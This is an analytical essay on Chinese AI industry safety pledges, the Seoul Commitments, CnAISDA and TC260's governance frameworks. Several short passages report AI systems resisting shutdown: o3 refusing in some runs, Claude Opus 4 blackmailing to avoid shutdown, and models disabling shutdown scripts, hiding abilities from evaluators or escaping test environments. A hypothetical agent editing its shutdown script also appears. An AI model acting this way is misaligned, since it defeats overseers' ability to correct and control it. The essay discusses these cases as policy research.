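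Colville cites a set of sample questions that a leading body in the drafting helped to create. They test whether a model treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power and the democratisation of Taiwan as undermining national unity. Under the same questions, academic research or public art could count as extremism. Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and gave assurances about the government's work for all ethnic groups. Alibaba's suggested some programmes but also praised the government's own. He tried only a few questions, but the answers will not surprise people familiar with Chinese chatbots.

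The main standard supports much of this. Colville says the CAC released the standards in March 2025, while SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) is dated 25 April and lists the market regulator (SAMR) and the national standards administration as issuers. These differences do not weaken his argument because, according to its introduction, the standard supports the registration process. The list of drafting organisations also fits his count. It includes Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, 01.AI, Ant Group, iFlytek and China Mobile, as well as affiliates of Alibaba, Huawei and 360.

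The question bank is less compulsory than Colville makes it sound, though it is probably fair to call it roughly compulsory in practice. Both the list of 31 risks and the figure of 2,000 questions appear in annexes marked as informative, which developers may treat as reference material. But the main text requires at least 90 percent of a model's sampled outputs to be free of the 31 risks, so a developer that ignored the list could not show that its model passed. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

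Political risks come first on the list but are only part of it. Eight risks fall under core socialist values, and these include subversion, terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five commercial wrongdoing, seven the violation of people's rights, and two inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The annex on testing recommends at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others, which means at least 400 questions on socialist values and 450 on discrimination. In its introduction to *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of the draft, CSET describes the standard as mainly a way to stop models from producing content the Party finds objectionable, with examples ranging from bullying and hate speech to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

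Another part of the annex strengthens Colville's case. Developers should also keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should not refuse, on subjects that include China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those it is asked. A chatbot therefore has to discuss these subjects in a way the regulator accepts and can't avoid politics altogether. That may be why Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models answered the Uyghur question with praise for the government instead of declining to answer.

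### From the standards to the pledge

Colville has shown what the CAC wants from a public chatbot, but his further claim that the pledge means the same thing is much less well supported.

CAICT, which sponsored the pledge and very probably wrote some of it, is not among the standard's drafters, and neither are Zhipu and Tencent. The overlap between drafters and signatories proves little, because companies help write a regulator's standards knowing they will have to follow them. Colville notes that the contributors included two scientists who had co-authored a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. He takes this as a further sign that the standards reflect how China understands AI safety. It seems at least as good a sign that the same people can work on political filtering for one purpose and on catastrophic risk for another.

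The pledge and the chatbot standard also differ in content. The standard's list of 31 risks does not include loss of control or mention biological or chemical weapons. The sixth promise in the pledge commits companies to assess possible "uncontrollable elements" in agents and in AI that operates physical machines, which the signatories can't have taken from that list. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an early draft of the technical document behind the standard did mention "long-term risks", including deception by AI systems and the production of biological weapons. The standards committee left these out of the first draft of the national standard, perhaps because the standard deals with what a public service tells its users. The pledge is broader and covers how a company develops AI in general.

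CAICT's own documents are the first official source to consult when interpreting the pledge. Its 2023 paper on governing large models reports that many researchers have warned that powerful AI could surpass human intelligence and become the dominant force on Earth. A CAICT report from mid-2024 calls the hidden safety risks of AI a sword of Damocles and cites Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, on AI taking over from humanity. CAICT also tests models for politically sensitive content, so its idea of *anquan* includes the political security that Colville emphasises. But it also includes loss of control, which CAICT was writing about before it offered companies a pledge.

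Colville's inference works best for the second promise, on testing. A company that has built a question bank for the CAC can call the exercise red-teaming and plausibly claim to have kept its promise. The inference works badly for the sixth promise, on frontier research, because the standard has no equivalent. A state-linked body could therefore have written the pledge even if Colville is wrong about what it means.

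### Singer's reply

Singer published his article in January 2025, months before Colville criticised it, but it suggests a reply. Singer argues that foreign ideas need a domestic version to gain legitimacy in China. If so, one would expect a state sponsor and official phrasing whether the borrowing was sincere or empty, and Colville's evidence that the pledge belongs to a Party-led system does not show which it was. Singer adds that the domestic version need not displace the foreign one. China regards its own Global AI Governance Initiative as complementary to the Bletchley Declaration and often praises the British-led process.

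Sheehan's history supports Singer's account of borrowing from abroad. While Chinese officials worked on rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, academics, companies and even state media studied foreign debates, including the one over New York City's rules on algorithmic transparency, and adapted ideas from them. But the same history shows how much borrowed ideas can change in China. The rules on recommendation algorithms let users switch the algorithms off, a provision European regulators would find familiar, but they also order platforms to "actively transmit positive energy". Colville could accept Singer's whole account of how red-teaming reached China and still maintain that it became largely a test of how models answer political questions.

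The weight Singer sees in MIIT's backing is also a reason not to treat the pledge as empty. A company that ignores a promise it wrote itself mainly risks its reputation, but one that ignores CAICT's text still has to deal with the institute, which tests its models and runs its industry alliance. Whose words the companies signed may not matter much to someone who wants Chinese companies to test for dangerous capabilities. It matters a great deal for judging the executives, because the more the ministry's backing pressures companies to sign, the less can be inferred from their signatures about the people in charge.

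That pressure has limits. A model that fails the CAC's requirements can't legally launch, whereas a company that neglects research on uncontrollable agents risks losing some goodwill at CAICT. A safety team with limited time will deal with the CAC's requirements first. Colville may therefore be right about what most of the signatories do, even if he is wrong about what they promised.

Singer also thought that the domestic pledge might lead more Chinese companies to join the Seoul Commitments. Two of the December signatories, MiniMax and 01.AI, did so in February 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent had also signed the domestic pledge but were not among that month's additions. Since the two texts make largely the same promises, a sponsor in Beijing seems to have mattered more to the largest companies than the substance of the promises.

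## The case that the pledges are addressed to foreign audiences

On a third reading, the Beijing and Seoul pledges are both mainly for readers abroad. They help China take part in international talks about AI, and they help Chinese companies win foreign customers and investors. On this reading, any protection they give executives who are nervous about discussing catastrophe is unplanned. The largest Chinese companies signed the Beijing pledge but not the Seoul one, which looks like a preference for speaking at home. However, the English version of the Beijing pledge, from the China AI Industry Alliance, describes self-discipline as the key to earning "the trust of the global community".

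This reading is compatible with the view that the December pledge expresses the state's position, because a government can address foreigners through its companies. It is harder to reconcile with the argument that the pledges shelter executives. A nervous executive needs protection from officials and critics in China, and a document that reassures a British minister may not provide it.

### Zhipu in Seoul

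The Seoul Commitments plainly had a foreign audience. According to Singer, the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit once they realised that a promise by frontier developers would mean much less without the world's second AI power. He doesn't name the companies or say how many there were, but he refers to them in the plural, so at least one besides Zhipu probably had the chance to sign and didn't.

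Britain made good use of the one signature it got. When Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, announced that leading companies had promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, she specified that this was "including from China and the UAE", as ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reported. Zhipu benefited too. The headline of the South China Morning Post's *China’s Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft* put a Beijing start-up in the company of two of the best-known technology firms in the world. The price was low, since the pledge was voluntary. (In 2025 AI Frontiers wrote that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled it, though the Future of Life Institute credited Zhipu with a published safety framework that November.)

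It is harder to establish whether Zhipu signed for the publicity. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, came closest to explaining the decision in a statement to the British government, but that was a general remark about responsibility and doesn't explain why Zhipu signed when larger rivals did not. Zhang may have been sincere. He mentioned the signature to a Beijing audience a month later, and in October 2025 he personally signed the superintelligence statement, which would be strange if he only wanted a respectable brand.

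There is some evidence for a commercial motive, but it comes from long after the Seoul signature. By March 2026 Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong, and the Beijing municipal government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) described growing interest from international investors in Chinese model developers. A company that plans to attract such investors has reason to look responsible to foreigners. But the article attributes the investors' interest to open-source models, performance and cost, not to a reputation for safety.

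### Signing without a sponsor

When Zhipu signed a foreign text at the Seoul summit in May 2024, it had no domestic pledge to cite, and its own government had not joined the summit's main declaration. Chinese representatives attended, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), but China was not among the countries that committed there to a network of AI safety institutes. China is also absent from the list of parties to the main declaration in Yang's *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* (2024), an article for the state-run China Daily.

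The China Daily article is also slight evidence of the official reaction. It appeared two days after the announcement, reported Zhipu's signature neutrally, and mentioned Zhipu before the other 15 companies. Yang quoted a Hong Kong business group that supported the commitments, but no Chinese official. An editor who thought Zhipu had embarrassed the country would be unlikely to have printed this. But China Daily publishes in English, largely for foreigners, so the article shows at most that the signature was considered acceptable to present to foreign readers. It also doesn't show whether Zhipu had asked anyone in Beijing for permission, which a young company with a regulator to satisfy might well have done privately.

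MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul list on 7 February 2025. Concordia AI dates the domestic pledge to 24 December 2024, so both companies had signed a Chinese text about six weeks before the foreign one. Singer had hoped for this sequence in his article, which appeared ten days before they joined the Seoul list.

The Paris summit explains the timing at least as well as the domestic pledge does. Signatories were due to share their work on safety frameworks by the time it opened on 10 February. Nvidia and Magic, a Californian start-up, joined the list on the same day as the two Chinese companies, and neither had been waiting for a pledge from CAICT, so somebody was evidently collecting signatures before the summit. China was also taking this summit more seriously than the first one. It sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, as Xi Jinping's special representative, whereas it had sent a vice-minister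 to Bletchley, as Concordia AI pointed out. Having two more Chinese companies on an international list suited that effort, but they may equally have signed because the British asked again.

The British government gave the two companies little publicity, if they wanted any. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' notice of the change mentions only "additional organisations", and the British technology ministry did not answer when MLex asked about the change.

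Zhipu signed a foreign pledge without a domestic sponsor, so a Chinese company evidently doesn't need one. Having a sponsor is also not enough, since the largest companies had one by then and still did not sign. Three signatures are too few to support much more than that. A domestic pledge may have made the decision easier for MiniMax and 01.AI, but they might have signed anyway.

All three Chinese companies on the Seoul list are start-ups, which may matter more than sponsorship. Alibaba and Tencent did not sign, but MLex reported that both had invested in two of the companies that did, Zhipu and MiniMax. 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, already knew two of the original signatories, Google and Microsoft, because he had been an executive at both.

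This pattern fits poorly with the idea that companies signed to gain access to foreign markets. Alibaba and Huawei had far more business abroad than any of the three start-ups, so they apparently had more use for foreign trust. The best reply is that such trust matters most to a company that foreigners barely know. A buyer in Singapore or Paris already has an opinion of Huawei. Huawei's difficulties in the West also concern national security, and a promise to publish risk thresholds would do little to resolve them. That explanation is reasonable, but it gives a commercial motive mainly to start-ups, and the large companies also signed the December pledge.

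### What CnAISDA is for

The diplomatic version of the argument has better evidence, most of it from CnAISDA, the network under whose name CAICT reissued the domestic pledge.

China had a practical reason to create such a body. In November 2024 the American government convened the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. China was not among the network's ten initial members, though some Chinese experts joined individual sessions. DigiChina could not establish whether the organisers had excluded China or China had been slow, but judged that the lack of a Chinese institute was at least part of the reason. Within three months China had a body that the official list of side events at the Paris summit called the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute. The body's website described its role as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with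 such institutes elsewhere.

The British and American institutes are government organisations that test models. CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing institutions:

- three universities and academic institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- three laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
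- two think tanks under MIIT: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development

In autumn 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become the national institute. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people for their study of CnAISDA, think the coalition spared the government from choosing among them. The coalition is centred at Tsinghua, where the association has its address and telephone number.

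DigiChina found no named director at the launch, but the most visible figures would make a good delegation to a summit. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, is the main public spokesperson. Andrew Yao is a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Xue Lan is a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises China's State Council. The website also features Wei Kai of CAICT.

AI Frontiers called CnAISDA "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". "Supervision system" alludes to the Third Plenum's call for a system to supervise AI safety, which many observers took to mean that China would set up an agency to test Chinese companies' most advanced models. CnAISDA does no such testing, although some of its members do. By mid-2025 it appeared to have no budget or staff of its own, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. Its website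 existed only in English, though an organisation meant to supervise Chinese companies such as DeepSeek would presumably have published in Chinese.

CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government is unclear, though an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed that the government backs it. Singer and colleagues suspect that the leadership supports CnAISDA largely to gain a place in global discussions, and much less out of worry about catastrophe, but they regard the experts themselves as sincere. In July 2024, before CnAISDA existed, Yao told the World AI Conference, an official event in Shanghai, that advanced AI amounted to a new species and that, if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". So he, at least, did not need a foreign audience to be blunt. But he is an eminent professor whom Xi has publicly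 praised, and a company founder might not be able to speak as freely.

So far the diplomacy has brought mixed results. In March 2025, a month after the launch in Paris, the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. Talking to the academy remained legal, but AI Frontiers expected the listing to discourage such conversations. Singapore has worked with the academy on attacking models to find their weaknesses. Speaking about safety in terms foreigners recognise may help a Chinese body more in places like Singapore than in Washington.

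### From Christmas Eve to Shanghai

CnAISDA did not exist when the 17 companies signed the December pledge, so its purpose is not evidence of why they signed. The circumstances of that first release do not suggest a campaign for foreign opinion. The companies endorsed the text on 24 December, when journalists in London and New York are especially hard to reach. According to Concordia AI, CAICT wanted the signatories' progress reports so it could compile good practices for the industry, and it referred the companies to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks. Although those frameworks were foreign, the work was domestic, and a pledge made only for display would not have needed it.

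The revised Framework came out in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, which had previously drawn an almost entirely Chinese crowd but now attracted many more visitors from abroad. According to the institute's account, which accompanies the text of CnAISDA's framework, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and David Patterson took part in the session, along with Yao and more than 20 other experts from China and elsewhere. The text was released in Chinese and English at the same time. It added a seventh promise, under which signatories would join global dialogues on AI safety and share their experience of assessing and preventing risks. A company could run all its models safely without doing any of this, so the promise makes most sense as a message to the people at the session.

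DeepSeek's absence from the second round is hard to explain on this reading, because that round was aimed most clearly at foreigners. AI Frontiers observed that the company, which had signed in December, was conspicuously missing. By July 2025 DeepSeek was probably the Chinese developer that foreigners knew and worried about most, so anyone choosing signatories to impress them would have wanted it first. It may have declined, or the organisers may have cared less about particular companies once CnAISDA's institutions were addressing foreign audiences.

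### Whose trust

The Framework's two versions do not always address the same people. In the Chinese preamble, self-discipline is the key to gaining 社会信任, "society's trust", while in the English version it is the key to gaining "the trust of the international community". A Chinese reader would naturally think of the public, customers and perhaps the government, and an English reader would think of other countries.

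The same translator rendered 社会 in the ordinary way elsewhere, in "challenges faced by society" and "social responsibilities". That makes an innocent explanation less likely, though the translator might still have read 社会 as "international community", since the usual Chinese term for that is 国际社会, literally "international society".

There are two further differences of the same kind:

- In the Chinese preamble, the signatories accept supervision by "all sectors of society" (社会各界). In English they are subject to "the oversight of all stakeholders", which could include foreigners.
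- The last promise ends in Chinese with bridging the "intelligence divide", after a passage on public education and training in skills. The English has the "global intelligence divide", which turns a promise about teaching people to use AI into one about helping poorer countries.

Each change is small, and translators often add a word to make a sentence sound natural, but all three direct the text towards readers outside China. The December pledge's English version is also evidence that the wording was not a slip, because it already referred to "the global community". In July somebody rewrote that whole sentence but kept the reference to a foreign audience.

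The Chinese wording from December would help establish when the two versions began to differ. If it also uses 社会信任 ("social trust"), the reference to foreigners has been only in the English from the beginning. If it uses 国际社会 ("international community") or another phrase for the world at large, CAICT removed that reference from the Chinese in July but kept it in the English, which would look much more deliberate.

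CnAISDA's name also differs between languages, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggest that the order is meant to suit each audience. The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris, which they reproduce in both languages, differs in a similar way. In the English version, countries are willing to cooperate on "AI safety and governance", while in the Chinese version they are willing to cooperate on AI *development* and safety governance. The English version also has a call for "early warning thresholds" for dangerous systems, which in the Chinese version is a call only for early warnings.

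The Paris document refers in both languages to systems that may bring "catastrophic or existential risks" to humanity, so the warning is not reserved for foreign readers. The versions differ in whom they are meant to please and what they put first. These differences are roughly what one would expect from a press office that knows its readers, and Western companies also describe themselves differently to a parliament and to their shareholders.

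### Cover at home from a text meant for abroad

Even if CAICT wrote the English sentence about trust entirely for foreigners, an executive in Beijing could still cite the pledge, and doing so might protect them.

A diplomatic purpose might even give executives better cover for talking about risk. CAICT told its Chinese readers that the Framework showed the industry's "open attitude" towards working with the world and that China would contribute its "wisdom" and "strength" to global AI safety. Praise from foreigners is useful at home, and state media made sure people there heard about it by covering the launch of CnAISDA extensively. An executive who raises loss of control in this setting is helping the country to lead, which is much safer than spreading alarm.

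The difference between the Chinese and English texts also helps the companies with nationalist critics. Only the English version mentions the international community, which might suggest that Chinese companies answer to foreigners. In the Chinese version, the companies seek the trust of society and accept its supervision, so an executive who quoted it would sound like a good citizen.

The objection is logically sound. A pledge can be meant for a foreign audience and also protect executives at home, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other. But if diplomacy explains the July text's international promise, its English wording and the choice of Shanghai, there is no need to suppose that frightened executives wanted any of them. The protection could be real and still have had no influence on whether the companies signed.

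The companies' behaviour does not fit easily with the view that the pledge is addressed to foreigners. CNBC's questions in September 2026 were an ideal opportunity to tell a foreign audience about it, but the four signatories that CNBC asked did not mention it. CAICT and CnAISDA have been much readier to present the pledge abroad. If it is a message to the world, the institutes seem to be sending it, and the companies have mostly just signed it.

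## What the texts say about severe risk

In the Seoul Commitments, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments published, companies promise safety frameworks "focused on severe risks" and tests for "severe and novel threats". The two Chinese texts, the December 2024 Commitments and the July 2025 Framework, do not contain the word "severe" or "catastrophic", and neither mentions weapons or a threat to humanity.

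The gravest general statement in the Chinese pledge is in its preamble, where the signatories say they are aware of "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". The Chinese preamble of July 2025 takes this phrase almost word for word from President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which CAICT summarises in a December 2024 report on AI risk as warning of 难以预知的各种风险和复杂挑战 ("various unpredictable risks and complex challenges").

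### Promise by promise

Under the Seoul text, a company has to set a threshold at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it chose that threshold and give specific examples of situations that would cross it. It then monitors how close its models come and applies safeguards. If no safeguards can keep a model below the threshold, the company promises not to develop or deploy it at all. Each company sets its own threshold and judges its own models, so a careless one could promise very little, though it must still choose a threshold whose breach somebody could detect.

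The Chinese texts contain nothing like this procedure.

| Subject | Seoul Commitments, May 2024 | December 2024 Commitments | July 2025 Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for severe risk | Each company sets them and gives examples of intolerable risk | None; each company sets "realistic" risk baselines | As in December |
| Not developing or deploying a model | Promised if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | No promise | No promise |
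| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for "severe and novel threats" | Before a release or update; large-model tests give priority to general abilities and use in fields such as education and finance | As in December |
| Open-source release | No specific promise; security for unreleased model weights | "Appropriate" safety measures | As in December |
| Transparency | Public reporting, with exceptions; more detail for governments | Disclosure of safety measures, model limits and potential risks | As in December |
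| Loss of control | Not named | Assess "uncontrollable elements" in agents and embodied AI | Not named |
| Misuse | Assess foreseeable misuse | Not named | Assess misuse and prevent it in "high-risk scenarios" |

The nearest Chinese equivalent to a threshold is the risk baseline. In the July text, which CnAISDA released in Chinese and English, the Chinese for "realistic" is 符合实际需求的, literally "that meets practical needs". The English suggests a sober estimate of risk, while the Chinese could as easily mean a standard that suits the business. Neither version sets a consequence for falling short of the baseline. A company could use the clause to adopt a Seoul-style threshold, but it could also set a baseline that its chatbot must not leak customers' data.

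All three texts include red-teaming. Singer describes the red-teaming promised in both the Seoul and December texts as a way to identify severe threats. That is accurate for Seoul but overstates the December text, which doesn't specify what the red team should look for. Its priorities for testing large models are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could test all of these thoroughly without checking whether its model can help someone make a pathogen.

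The Chinese transparency pledge has no exception for commercial secrets, while the Seoul text lets a company withhold information that would increase risk or reveal too much about its business. But the December signatories can tell the public about potential risks "through model documentation, service agreements, or others", so a company could meet the pledge by stating little more in its service agreement than that its chatbot makes mistakes. The Seoul signatories also promise to share more detail with trusted actors, including their home governments. The Chinese text has no such clause and has little need for one, because the CAC gets access to public models before their release.

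Of the three texts, only the December one refers to loss of control, and only faintly. The Seoul text names few dangers because each signatory has to describe, in its own safety framework, the situations it would find intolerable. A company shares the Seoul wording with 15 others, but the frightening examples have to appear under its name alone. This is a drawback for a company worried about standing out, though it is unknown whether this kept Alibaba or Tencent from signing. In the December text, all the dangers are in the shared wording. They are few and mild, and no company has to add its own.

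### The change in Commitment VI

The last of the six December promises concerns frontier research. In the version from the China AI Industry Alliance, companies promise to assess risks, including "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements", in new applications such as embodied intelligence (AI that controls a robot or another physical machine) and agents based on large models. They also promise to share their research findings with the public.

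In July 2025 the drafters kept the promise of research and publication but removed the sentence about biases and uncontrollable elements. In its place, signatories would assess the risk of people abusing AI systems in "frontier fields" and prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios". (The English text has "abuse" for 滥用, which also means "misuse".)

A hypothetical incident shows the difference between the December and July texts. A company tests an office agent and finds that it has edited the script meant to shut it down. Nobody has misused the agent, but it has become harder to control. The December text clearly covers this case, and under it the company should assess the problem and share what it learns. The July text covers it only through a general promise to prevent risks in frontier fields.

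In the second incident, a user with no training in biology gets a model to explain how to make a virus more dangerous. The July text covers this well. The December text covers it only by a general phrase about risks in cutting-edge applications, since none of its examples involves a malicious user.

Neither Chinese text would require the company to withdraw the agent or the model. Under the Seoul Commitments, the company would have promised not to deploy either system if its risk exceeded the company's threshold and no safeguard could bring it back below.

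A company that signed in December could therefore claim to have acknowledged that agents and robots may have elements it cannot control, and to have promised to study those elements, but not to have acknowledged a danger to humanity. The reference to uncontrollable elements comes at the end of a list that starts with bias, and a warehouse robot that ignores its stop button would fit it.

A company that adopted the July text could claim to have acknowledged that other people may abuse its products in dangerous settings. It would also have accepted a stronger duty by promising to prevent such abuse as well as assess it. But "high-risk scenarios" might mean a weapons laboratory or a hospital, and the company would have acknowledged nothing specific about systems that escape control. Misuse is also a more comfortable subject for a business, because the wrongdoer is a customer, whereas an uncontrollable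 agent is a defect in the company's own product.

The deletion may not have been aimed at loss of control. The revision also removed the mentions of bias and discrimination, so somebody replaced the whole sentence, perhaps thinking that "frontier risks" covered everything. CAICT describes the revision as an expansion and lists the prevention of frontier risks among the new content, but doesn't mention that anything was removed.

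CAICT still discussed uncontrollable elements in some detail in its January 2026 report on safety governance, six months after it led the release of a text that omitted them. The report recounts that, in the same month as that release, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and other scientists signed a statement in Shanghai calling for red lines on the behaviour of AI. It also describes tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 runs, and a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 84 percent of the time to avoid a shutdown.

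Executives can also still cite the older wording, "uncontrollable elements," if their companies signed the December text. CAICT was still counting signatures to that text in January 2026, when the total had reached 22.

### What officials had already published

Three months before the December pledge, TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, released the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). Despite the similar name, it is unrelated to the July 2025 Framework. It lists 26 risks, and the last is that AI might try to seize control from humans. Another is that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The same entry covers cyberweapons that find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically.

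The December pledge is much milder. It has no counterpart to the entry on weapons, and its reference to "uncontrollable elements" is a weaker version of the entry on seizing control. TC260 also recommended specific measures, such as keeping sensitive data about these weapons out of training sets and tracing what AI systems are ultimately used for. It proposed that systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold" should have to register and meet safety requirements, but it did not suggest a halt. The pledge, which 17 companies signed after this official document came out, has no capability threshold.

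TC260's commitment to addressing loss of control was limited. It listed the risk under "ethical risks", next to discrimination and changing attitudes to employment. Its technical measures for ethical risks mostly concern biased data and outputs. Only one measure, emergency controls, might help against a system that seeks power, and TC260 recommended it only for key sectors such as government departments and critical infrastructure.

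CAICT's publications make the gap harder to explain as ignorance. The institute wrote in January 2026 that it had drafted the December text through the AIIA, which settles the question of authorship that Singer and Colville had left open. In the month of the pledge it also published its own report on risk governance, and the report is far blunter:

- It warns that misuse of AI's capabilities in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons could threaten the safety of all humanity.
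- It cites the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed in 2023, on misuse or unintended loss of control leading to serious or even catastrophic consequences.
- It tells readers that the Seoul signatories promised to set "risk thresholds" and to pause development and deployment when risks are too great.
- It advises organisations to consider delaying or cancelling deployment when a high-priority risk would weigh heavily on a particular application and they cannot reduce it soon.

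The pledge includes neither thresholds nor halting, although the institute that drafted it had already described both to Chinese readers and recommended a modest version of one.

The difference comes partly from the kind of document. A committee can list a danger at no cost, but a company that promises to act on it has to pay people to do the work. The pledge does commit companies to things a list of risks cannot, such as appointing a safety leader and testing models before release. But cost doesn't explain why the pledge doesn't mention weapons, because the promise to research frontier risks could have included them without requiring anyone to hire more engineers.

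The July 2025 Framework for companies compares even less well. It uses neither "catastrophic" nor "existential", though CnAISDA's Paris document had already referred to "catastrophic or existential risks".

### Official language after July 2025

Chinese officials have since become much more explicit. TC260 released the second version of its framework in September 2025, two months after the July text. Sheehan and Singer (2025) wrote in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that it contained perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI models inevitably take in knowledge useful for weapons during training. The new version warned that terrorists might obtain such knowledge through AI. It recommended "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" so that people could stop a system quickly in extreme situations. An appendix put human control first among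 the principles of trustworthy AI. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an explanation of the document, thought the new version had brought existential risks into policy.

Sheehan and Singer are cautious about the framework's significance. It is not binding and covers nearly 30 risks, and control over politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far. They judge that China still gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, in both words and practice. But they think the document was written mainly for Chinese readers, partly because TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, so the passages on catastrophe are unlikely to be only diplomatic politeness.

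In May 2026, the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry (MIIT) issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The policy requires developers to improve their ability to detect improper behaviour by an agent, intervene, block it and recover. MIIT, which oversees CAICT, signed this policy on a subject that had dropped out of the pledge ten months earlier.

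TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, describes AI in its preface as showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which a system helps to make itself more capable, and raises the question of whether AI's development might exceed human foresight and control. The committee proposes studying common rules for "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险) and lists human survival among the things that timely measures should protect. A boxed passage covers models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators or broke out of test environments into real systems. The day after the release, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry spoke of AI "getting out of control" and, according to ETV Bharat, also said that China takes seriously both the inherent and the secondary risks of AI. TC260's "secondary" risks include AI escaping human control.

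The third version still calls the promotion of innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), and it too is guidance without legal force. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators could still use it to judge companies, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). If he is right, a company may soon be judged by a stricter standard on loss of control than the one in its own pledge.

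Reuters reported that Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as powerful but governable through standards, regulation and state oversight. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told the agency that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". TC260 can write about dangers to human survival because it follows them in the next chapter with a countermeasure and a government body to supervise it. A company that used the same words without offering a remedy would sound very different.

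### Why the pledge has no red lines

Singer's explanation is that China wants AI to lift its growth, and that firm red lines could have looked too restrictive so soon after the crackdown on technology companies. This fits official priorities, since every version of TC260's framework that ranks them puts innovation first.

That explanation is incomplete, though, because the state was quite willing to be restrictive about subjects it cared about, as the CAC-backed standards for chatbots show. TC260 had also proposed its registration threshold in the same political climate. If the government disliked looking strict, it did so only on some subjects, and it apparently did not consider catastrophic risk important enough to justify looking strict.

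The mix of signatories may explain what the December text leaves out as much as politics does. The Seoul text applies only to frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The December text applies to AI of any kind, and its signatories include a facial-recognition company, Megvii, and two telecom operators. A promise about when to stop training a frontier model would have meant little to some of them. Drafters who want the whole industry to sign tend to choose promises that every company can keep, and a telecom operator can more easily make promises about data security than about biological weapons.

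Measurement is another difficulty, because a threshold is useful only if somebody can test for it. In January 2026, CAICT complained that methods for identifying and testing AI risks were seriously inadequate. It gave the use of AI for biological and chemical weapons as an example of an event whose probability is hard to calculate. Sheehan and Singer also judged that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind America's. But the Seoul signatories faced the same immature science and allowed their approaches to change over time. The December drafters, who borrowed red-teaming from Seoul, could have borrowed that solution too.

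Open-source releases give some Chinese companies a commercial reason to avoid a promise about stopping. TC260's third version notes that users may remove or weaken an open-source model's safety mechanisms, and that its developer cannot repair every copy. A company that publishes its weights, as DeepSeek and Alibaba both do, would find it harder to show that its safeguards keep a severe risk below a threshold. Meta and Mistral also published open models, but they still signed in Seoul.

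There may also be a feeling that drawing red lines is the state's job. CAICT's documents use the phrase mainly for banned content. The January 2026 report gives Alibaba as its example of a company setting red lines, with rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. Its example for frontier risks is OpenAI, whose framework allows it to deploy only models below a set level of risk. CAICT apparently saw setting capability thresholds as something foreign laboratories do, although it recommended that Chinese companies also define criteria for frontier risk.

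These explanations are compatible, and the breadth of the membership combined with Singer's point about growth probably explains most of the omission. Fear of official displeasure might deter a company from naming a forbidden subject, but it explains much less here, because TC260 had publicly named weapons and loss of control, in two languages, before the companies signed.

### The strong claim against the wording

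The strong claim about protection is that a joint pledge lets companies say what no executive could. To support that claim, the December text would have to include a sentence that the authorities would have disliked. The phrase "uncontrollable elements" is the obvious candidate, but it fails because the CAC's own committee had already published something much more alarming. Anyone who could quote an official document could already discuss the subject.

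Two details in the pledge go beyond TC260's official risk list of September 2024. The pledge connects uncontrollability with agents and embodied AI, neither of which the list mentions. It also has a line on safety measures for open-source releases, whereas Sheehan and Singer date the first authoritative Chinese discussion of open-model risks to September 2025. Both details concern products that signatories were developing or selling, so the companies may well have helped to add them.

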